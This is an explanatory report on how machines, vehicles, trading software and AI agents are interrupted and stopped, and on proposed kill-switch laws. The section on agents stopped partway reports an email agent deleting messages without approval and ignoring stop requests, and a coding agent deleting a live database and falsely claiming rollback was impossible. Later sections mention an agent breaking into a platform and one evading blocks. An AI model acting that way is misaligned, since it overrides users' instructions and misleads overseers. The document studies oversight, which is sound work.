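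Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many contain a drug library, a list of drugs with dose and rate limits, so the pump can warn a nurse who enters ten times the intended amount. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) studied 70 recalls in the FDA's most serious class and found that giving too much or too little fluid was an important source of risk.

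Some pumps can receive a new drug library while they are running but begin to use it only after a restart. This is a sensible safe point because a patient on norepinephrine keeps getting the drug at the rate the nurse set, and the dose limits don't change halfway through an infusion.

The drawback is that the hospital doesn't control when the update takes effect. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pumps, and each has a 20% chance of being restarted on a given day. After a week, about 210 would still have the old limits. Pumps that run continuously in intensive care are restarted least often, so the pumps treating the sickest patients would tend to keep the old limits longest. If 50 pumps there had only a 2% chance of a restart each day, about 43 would still have the old limits after a week.

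This hardly matters for a routine change, but if the old library contains a dangerous mistake, the hospital shouldn't wait for pumps to restart by themselves. Staff could bring a second pump that already has the new library and transfer the infusion to it, as nurses do when they change a norepinephrine syringe. They would need a list of the version each pump is running, not just confirmation that every pump has downloaded the new one.

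Long-running agents have the same weakness if they read their instructions only at the start of a job. A company might lower its spending limit and find three weeks later that an agent on a month-long task was still using the old one. Limits on what an agent may do are best enforced outside the agent, for instance by the bank, so that a change takes effect at once without disturbing the work.

### An update that reached everyone at once

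In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike chose when to send the update, so hospitals could not wait for a quieter time or test it on a few machines first.

This was the opposite of the pacemaker update in almost every respect. Abbott's patch went to one patient at a time, with a trained person present and a backup mode running, and after most failures the device would have returned to its old software. The crashed hospital PCs had no backup mode and often couldn't recover automatically. As with the lender's chatbots, a fallback meant for single failures was little help when so many machines failed at once. A hospital should therefore keep the emergency copy of its records on paper,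 or on machines that don't receive the same updates at the same time as the main system.

A staged rollout would have caught a fault like CrowdStrike's, which disabled so many machines so quickly that a trial on a few hundred would have revealed it within minutes. The delay for everyone else would have been short, which matters for security software because customers remain exposed to new attacks while they wait.

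Staging is much less effective against rare faults. If Abbott had first tried its update on 1,000 patients, with a risk of one in 24,500 of a device getting permanently stuck, it would have had a 96% chance of seeing no such failure. It would have needed about 73,500 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A small trial therefore protects an operator against an update that breaks most agents, but not against one that makes one agent in 20,000 pay the wrong person. The rare fault will probably reach full deployment before anyone sees it, so the operator has to rely on a fallback and a way to remedy the harm.

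### What recalls and incident reports can show

By October 2017, less than two months after the pacemaker patch came out, the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none describing serious harm. The Wall Street Journal counted the reports in the FDA's database for an article that Fox Business republished. Abbott declined to say how many patients had received the update, so patients deciding whether to get it could hardly judge the risk from the reports. Twelve malfunctions would be a rate of 1% among 1,200 updated patients but only 0.05% among 24,000. Abbott later published a rate of 0.05% for pacemakers.

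Recall counts are a misleading measure of failed updates because the FDA's definition of a recall includes corrections made where the device is. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) uses the word correctly in this sense, though no patient had to return a pacemaker. Counting recalls would treat this repair as a failed update, along with every other flaw that a manufacturer found and fixed.

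It can also be hard to tell whether two reports concern the same fault. Seven weeks after the virus-scan incident, the maker of Merge Hemo began a recall because the monitor might fail to communicate with the PC when staff turned the system on. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software* (2017) gives the cause as software design and lists 242 sites that might have the affected versions. The symptom resembles the one in February, but the circumstances and stated cause are different, and the entry has nothing about virus scans. It also doesn't give the number of times the fault occurred or the number of procedures that went smoothly.

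Similar gaps affect medical devices that use AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) looked up 691 such devices and found adverse events on file for only 36. Those 36 accounted for 489 events, including 30 injuries and one death. Some of the other 655 devices had probably malfunctioned too. Hospitals may not have noticed or reported the problems, and some of the devices were new or perhaps little used.

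The same study found that 85 of 113 recalls involved software. This doesn't show that software is the main danger, because 27 of the recalls concerned a single device, and the figures don't separate faults introduced by an update from faults that had been there since the start. Gao and colleagues also note that an adverse event may have happened around the time someone used a device without the device having caused it.

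Case reports are much better at showing how an update can go wrong than how often it does. One woman's shocks were enough to show that a transmitter patch could disrupt an old implant, and one black screen was enough reason to stop hourly scans during procedures, since stopping them has almost no downside. Deciding whether to update hundreds of thousands of working devices requires knowing how often updates fail, which means also counting the updates that caused no problems. A company that runs AI agents can collect these counts from the start by automatically logging every patch, pause and restart, and whether the work resumed correctly.

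## Operating records of vehicles, trading software and AI agents

A pacemaker in backup mode will keep most hearts beating for three minutes wherever the patient is, but a car has no fallback that is safe everywhere. Standing still is usually the best thing a car can do after hitting someone and one of the worst things it can do on a motorway, so its software has to judge the situation correctly before it can stop safely. One robotaxi moved when it should have stayed put, and more than a thousand others mistakenly stood still in traffic.

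### A pullover with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision and began to pull over while she was pinned between the wheels. The taxi dragged her 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

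Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The taxi could also have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises an investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which blamed three errors: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

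So the car had a suitable fallback, but its software chose the other one based on wrong information. The Simplex architecture has the same weakness. Right after a collision is also a bad time to trust the software's picture of its surroundings, because the software has just failed to prevent the collision.

Suppose, using invented figures, that staying in the lane after a collision does 1 unit of harm on average, mostly by blocking traffic, and that pulling over with someone trapped underneath does 1,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. Few cars could establish that seconds after hitting a person, so the default should be to stay put until somebody has checked underneath.

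### Waiting for an answer in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each car stops and takes its turn. Sometimes they send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

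*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, puts the number of stalled Waymo cars at over 1,500. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Such backlogs grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 50 arrive, about 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes for an answer. In normal conditions the same staff might answer everyone within seconds.

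The off-switch game assumes that an agent loses nothing by asking a human first. In the blackout, each question left a car standing in the road, and the people most harmed, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance, had no say in whether the car should ask. Waymo says it introduced the requests out of caution in its early days. It responded to the blackout by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The company could also have reduced the harm by having cars find somewhere to park before they asked.

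For four years, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for the state in which a driverless car may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as highly automated. Smith also points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free the cars in a particular order, just as Kramer and Magee's components have to stop in a particular order. This is hard if the software treats each car's request separately.

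Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves, because returning them all at once would have added to the congestion. The stop was orderly but came late, after the cars had already made the congestion worse.

### Waymo's freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere else the same day. Waymo said it had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel continued.

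It is not publicly known whether the cars finished the freeway trips they had already begun. Neither Waymo's statement nor its official filing on earlier freeway restrictions covers those trips. Restricting the service most naturally means that Waymo stopped offering new freeway trips, which would have let cars already on the freeway finish their trips or leave at the next exit. That would also be the sensible approach, because a car traveling at 65 miles per hour reaches an exit two miles away in less than two minutes, whereas stopping on the freeway could cause a crash.

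Waymo's decision about trips under way probably mattered much less than when the pause began. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, or about one every four and a half days across the fleet. At that rate, letting every trip run for another half an hour would have carried roughly a one in 220 chance of another incident. But the pause began five days after the best-known incident, in which a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Three more incidents happened in those five days, all on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in any of the eleven incidents, and no vehicles collided.

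Waymo had acted faster in the spring. Its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes five cars driving past closure signs into freeway construction zones around Phoenix on 19 April, eight days after a similar event. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

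The return to service in June took longer and went through more hands:

- On 8 June a more senior Safety Board decided on a recall, which for these cars meant a software update.
- On 16 June Waymo began installing the update, which was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them.
- On 25 June it began to resume freeway driving.
- By 29 June every car capable of driving itself had the update.

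A good rule is to let a small group stop a service in a day but require more people and more evidence to restart it. The update did not solve the problem, since Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. In November the state took over the decision to restart. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the cars a hazard despite the corrective steps and restrictions already in place, and banned them from freeways until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the cause.

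The second recall Rivers describes concerns a much shorter interruption. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled to them by hand. Waymo had already fixed this fault in software when it filed the recall. An order to stop is of little use if the agent later resumes on its own, so a test of whether an agent obeys should run until the person who stopped it lets it go.

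### A car update that failed on the road

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent some of its Wrangler 4xe hybrids a software update for the infotainment system, which owners installed by clicking on a message. Bell (2025) reports in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that owners soon described error messages and sudden losses of power while driving.

The fault appeared during drives after the update was installed. One owner installed the update and lost power while driving around the block the next morning. The manufacturer's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), explains that after the update, the module that handles the car's wireless connection might not communicate properly with the processor that controls the hybrid engine, which could make the processor reset. If it reset while the car was moving, the car could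 lose power without warning.

Checking that a car is parked is a good way to tell whether an update is safe to install, but not whether the updated car will be safe to drive. Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* reports that some owners couldn't start their cars after an update, while others lost power on the highway, which is more dangerous. An update that fully tests the engine controls before letting the driver leave would keep some cars parked that would otherwise lose power on the road.

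The fault also started in the entertainment system, which seems to have little to do with driving. An engineer who looked only at that system would have found nothing that needed protecting. A company could miss a similar risk if it updates its invoice agent's calendar tool on the assumption that no payment depends on it.

Jeep cancelled the update and on Saturday evening sent out another that restored the old version. This one installed without asking owners, which was reasonable because waiting for them to click would have left more of them driving faulty cars. But the car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes somewhere with good mobile coverage. Owners therefore had to start a car that might be unsafe to drive to repair it, and had to know to leave it parked. Over the weekend, some dealers didn't know that an update had caused the trouble.

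The recall covered 24,238 cars. By 15 October the manufacturer had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, and knew of no accidents or injuries. If those records came from 235 different cars, about 1% of the cars had a reported problem within five days. At that rate, a first release to 500 cars would have had a better than 99% chance of revealing at least one problem. However, Jeep would have had to wait a few days before releasing the update to everyone else, because many of the affected cars would have seemed healthy if checked immediately after installation.

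### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software can do more damage every second it runs, whereas a car that loses power stops. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no ready way to halt its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US financial regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, gives an unusually full account of what happened.

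Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done part of this job, sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anyone turned Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

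In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The engineers reused the marker that had once switched on Power Peg, so a marked order went through the new programme on a server with the new code but started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

From 27 July a technician copied the new code onto a few servers at a time, but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. A staged rollout like this reveals a fault only if the first systems do the work that the change affects. These servers were not yet doing that work, because the programme that would send them live orders had not begun.

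On the morning of 1 August, starting at about 8:01, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with the message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The hour and a half before the main market opened at 9:30 was Knight's best safe point, because disconnecting the router then would have interrupted very little trading.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth began to buy and sell without limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarm, didn't display the account's $2 million limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. They had no procedure for halting the router, so the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

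Then they tried a rollback by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders with the marker were still arriving, so those servers started Power Peg too.

Knight's old version was safe only while it received no marked orders, and Knight had begun accepting them that morning. Rolling back seemed reasonable because it is usually a sensible first response to a bad update, and the problem looked like one from the trading floor. The hotel software in the earlier example had a similar problem when a cancellation reached a version that used different booking numbers. Before a rollback, an operator should check that the earlier version can handle the work now arriving. If there is no time to check, it is better to hold the incoming work first.

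In 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades for 212 customer orders. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the router would have delayed customers' orders and might have lost Knight some business, but almost certainly less than $10 million a minute. By the timing rule given earlier, Knight should have disconnected the router as soon as anyone saw that something was badly wrong, and looked for the cause afterwards.

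A router that stopped itself automatically when the account passed its $2 million limit would have stopped even sooner, within about a second, because the unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Stopping the router still left Knight with the unwanted positions, and the $460 million was its loss on those.

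Less than a year earlier, another Knight system had kept using test data after a weekend drill, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million on the Monday morning. Knight changed that system but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The regulator criticised this narrow response and concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had to decide for themselves whether to halt part of a major broker's business or keep searching for the fault.

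### How people interrupt AI agents

Knight's staff rarely had to stop their software, so they had far less practice at it than people who work with AI agents. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code, with about ten sessions of experience, interrupted it in around 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. If interruptions are independent and equally likely in every turn, the chance of at least one in a ten-turn session is about 40% for the new users and 61% for the experienced ones.

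The experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to notice a mistake and step in as it works.

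This may well be an efficient way to supervise a programming agent, whose edits the user can usually reverse. It is riskier with payments, because interrupting ten seconds after a transfer is too late, whereas refusing the transfer would have prevented it. The figures also don't show that experience makes people better at interrupting, because people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may have been different from the start and may give it harder tasks.

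Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In 35% of its pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before taking an action. Only the requests for approval clearly guarded against unwanted actions, though questions about the approach can also prevent them.

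Questions from a coding agent seldom do harm, because a half-written program can be left overnight. But one person supervising many agents can face a backlog like Waymo's. If 20 agents each ask one question an hour and a proper answer takes five minutes, the supervisor has 100 minutes of questions to answer every hour, and will either answer carelessly or leave agents waiting.

Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so people will get less practice at stepping in for each piece of work. The study counted interruptions and their reasons, but it didn't measure the state of the work at each interruption or how much of it people had to repair.

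### Agents stopped partway and models withdrawn

A few users have described trying to stop an agent that was doing damage. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked a personal OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails without her approval. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there. She thought the agent had shortened its record of the conversation because her inbox was so large, and had lost her instruction to wait as a result.

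She could stop the agent only because she could reach the machine. As in many of Munirathinam's runs, asking it to stop was not enough. Nobody needed the job finished, so she didn't have to hand it over, and her only concern was the emails that had already gone.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database after Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. An operator who had believed the agent would have started rebuilding the records by hand.

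Companies also withdraw models that people are still using. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after it announced the date. Users could continue their old conversations with a newer model. Someone halfway through drafting a report could therefore carry on with the complete written record, and would mainly lose a familiar way of working. Two weeks is also long enough to finish most chat tasks.

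The interruption would be more serious for a company whose agent had spent a month negotiating with suppliers. The new model would inherit the record of what the old one had promised but might interpret it differently, and the suppliers would not know that the model had changed. There seem to be no public figures on how many long-running tasks a model's withdrawal has cut short, or on what happened to those tasks. A provider could reduce the problem by closing the old model to new tasks on one date and switching it off on a later one, as in Kramer and Magee's method.

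### What companies disclosed

In early communications with some regulators, Cruise reported that its car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that the car had dragged her. Anyone who read only that account would have concluded that the car stopped correctly. Cruise later published the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose lawyers interviewed 88 people. The lawyers found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, officials a 45-second video of the dragging but had not pointed it out aloud. They did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive.

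San Francisco's officials had a similar difficulty after the blackout. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car. Anyone would need those figures to work out whether more staff, fewer questions from the cars or a better place to wait would have prevented the jam. The record of Knight Capital is far more complete because a regulator investigated and published its findings, but regulators rarely do this for failures that cost little.

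Nearly all of these cases also lack a comparison. A robotaxi that pulls over after a minor collision and prevents a second crash doesn't make the news, so one terrible pullover can't show how often pulling over is the wrong choice. Knight is a partial exception, because seven servers with the new code handled the marked orders correctly while the eighth did not, and the same seven began to fail once staff removed the code. This comparison is close to an experiment and leaves little doubt about the cause.

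Nobody outside Waymo can tell from its freeway incidents whether the June update helped. The company reported 13 cars entering construction zones in April and May, and 11 incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. But the fleet had changed by then, and the company may have counted the two sets differently. Outsiders also don't know how many closures the cars handled correctly in each period.

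## Laws, standards and company rules on who may interrupt

California could ban Waymo's cars from its freeways in November because state law already gave its motor vehicle department power over driverless cars. No US regulator has comparable power over AI agents in general, although several proposals would create such a power. Most of them address who may order a stop. Older rules for factory machines and cars also cover how the machine should stop and what state it should end up in.

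### Stops in factories and cars

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. The designer assesses the risks in advance to choose between the two. Cutting the power at once suits many machines, but a magnetic gripper would drop its load. The emergency stop overrides everything else the machine is doing, and resetting the button must not restart the machine.

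This standard sensibly lets the designer, who has time to think, decide how the machine stops, while letting anyone nearby decide when to stop it. Someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller can therefore stop the machine without knowing anything about the motor.

For an invoice agent, a category 0 stop would kill the program, perhaps in the middle of a payment. A category 1 stop would settle the open payment and then withdraw the agent's access to the bank. A category 2 stop would pause the agent but leave its access in place, which is fine for a short break but a poor choice if the agent may be faulty. A category 1 stop relies on software that may be broken, so it should have a time limit after which something else cuts the agent off.

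UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in their lane while the driver does something else. When the driver has to take over, the car issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, turning on its hazard lights and slowing to a standstill. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting this, but it may start at once after a severe fault. If the car can detect the reason for the handover in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there.

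Ten seconds is enough for most drivers, but just under one in 100 of the young drivers described earlier would still not have responded, and the manoeuvre is the fallback for them. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 160 metres and nine seconds to stop. An orderly stop therefore takes about 19 seconds and half a kilometre of clear road. Under the regulation, the manoeuvre only has to keep the risk as low as possible, and it may end with the car standing in a traffic lane.

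Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people for loans or jobs. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The EU planned to apply this rule from 2 August 2026, but has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

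The Act doesn't define a safe state. The lender with the loan-approval chatbots could stop all of them between applications, which would leave no file half processed but would still stop lending. A stricter reading would require that someone can handle the applications still waiting. The Act would also leave out many agents. For example, an agent that pays ordinary invoices is probably not high-risk.

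### The AI Kill Switch Act

US lawmakers often call a means of quickly interrupting an AI system a "kill switch". The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to have one. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

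Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end all access to it, suspend particular users, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, or another proportionate action, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

First, the Secretary would have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

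- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes this as a power over systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm, but the bill requires an incident to have happened already. If ten deaths were the only test, the order would come far too late. The loss-of-control test could apply too easily, because it sets no minimum harm and, read literally, would cover a coding agent that changed one safety setting without permission. The Secretary would therefore have wide discretion, limited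 mainly by the word "proportionate".

Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered this incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, while this one began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

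The bill only briefly addresses services that depend on the model. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the rules don't have to include any of this.

After an emergency order, the company must tell users "as soon as practicable" and explain how the order might affect them. This notice could come after the model has stopped, so a hospital might learn of the order when its software stops responding. The bill gives users no time to finish their work and doesn't require a safe state. It also sets no test for when an order should end.

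A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken stop could last a week before the first review was over. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, but the bill has no penalty for carrying one out carelessly, so a company would have good reason not to give its customers an extra hour.

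A small amendment would deal with much of this. Unless waiting would be dangerous, an order could first stop the model from accepting new tasks, then shut it down an hour later. Kramer and Magee's method does roughly this for ordinary software.

By 30 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents, and the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. McEachran also advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, which is good advice whatever happens to the bills, because a company can lose its model for many other reasons.

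### California's recommendations

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not create one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

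Two months later, the state published recommendations that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

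It makes sense for the state to be a last resort, because the company knows far more about what its model is doing and should normally act first. But somebody has to decide how long a company may delay before that counts as refusing. A company that asks for two hours to move hospitals to another model may be stalling, or it may be acting responsibly. The governor's summary doesn't address this question or services that depend on the model.

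None of this is law yet. California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### The June shutdown

The US government has in effect already used a kill switch, without any law designed for it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

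Although the order was written narrowly, its effect was worldwide. A government that wants to stop only some uses needs to know beforehand whether the company can separate them from the rest. Rozenshtein also notes that a ban covering employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The timing was also bad, because work that stopped on Friday evening could have waited more than 60 hours if a company's fallback was a clerk who had just gone home for the weekend. Both models were new, so few customers can have depended on them heavily. The same order against an older model might have done much more harm.

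HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them.

Whether the government was right to act depends on disputed facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but criticises the order as "standardless". He wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

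In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also complains that the government has neither a standard way to evaluate such risks nor proportionate remedies. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that the newer proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

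### Choosing the least disruptive stop

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from the research centre CSET at Georgetown University, suggest questions that an official should answer before ordering a stop:

- Where does the incident originate?
- What is the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt it?
- Who controls that intervention, and how can the official contact them?
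- How will somebody check that it worked?

The second question matters a great deal because interventions differ in size. Suppose a model is working on 100,000 tasks, and 1% of them are at a point where a sudden stop would leave a harmful partial effect. Shutting down the model would leave about 1,000 such effects, while suspending one customer with 50 tasks would leave an average of 0.5.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a narrow intervention will be enough. When email providers blocked the Qwen agent that billed strangers, it switched to another service. A narrow stop is a good first attempt if someone can quickly see whether it has worked and the agent does little harm in the meantime. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that an agent's escape from its test environment may justify a broader intervention.

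The list leaves out timing. An official should also ask what the system is doing, who depends on it, and what will take over. Even disconnecting a single chip, which is about as narrow as a stop can be, could do harm if that chip is running an agent halfway through a database migration.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible steps in order of escalation. The developer or the company using the model first monitors it, then disconnects it from the network or cancels its passwords. Next, the developer shuts down the model, and then the data centre operator shuts down the building. If these steps fail, the government can try to make internet companies cut the connection, and finally have the electricity cut off.

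Each step can fail. The agent may have passwords that nobody knows about, or copies of the model may be running on computers outside the developer's control. Cutting the electricity is the bluntest step and may not work, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. If companies won't act, the realistic route is through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision.

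In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), the AI researcher Mark Nitzberg suggests building the switch into the chips. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came. This would work even if nobody could reach the data centre. But any failure in sending the messages would also stop every affected chip within about a minute, whatever it was doing. If the authorities' computers had an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused in 2024, the switch would shut down every agent that relied on it, including those working properly.

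### What the companies tell their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should raise concerns before it starts a task instead of abandoning it midway, since half-finished work can do more harm than finished work or none at all. Claude should also not resist when someone with legitimate authority wants to stop it. It may object, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

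Together, these two rules mean that an agent shouldn't choose to quit at a bad moment but should accept a person's order to stop even then. The person is therefore responsible for the timing, and the agent can help by mentioning what is unfinished. It remains unclear whether an agent in the middle of a payment may complete it before stopping. It would be best for the company using the agent to decide this beforehand, as a machine's designer does when choosing between stop categories 0 and 1.

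OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also prohibits them from pursuing goals such as evading shutdown. It requires any agreed period of autonomous work to have a shutdown timer, a time or condition that ends the work unless an authorised person extends it. This is a good rule because the agent knows when the stop is coming and can plan for it, for example by not starting an hour-long migration with ten minutes left. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility gave the agent no reason to plan for a stop. The timer also ends the work if the user has forgotten the agent is running.

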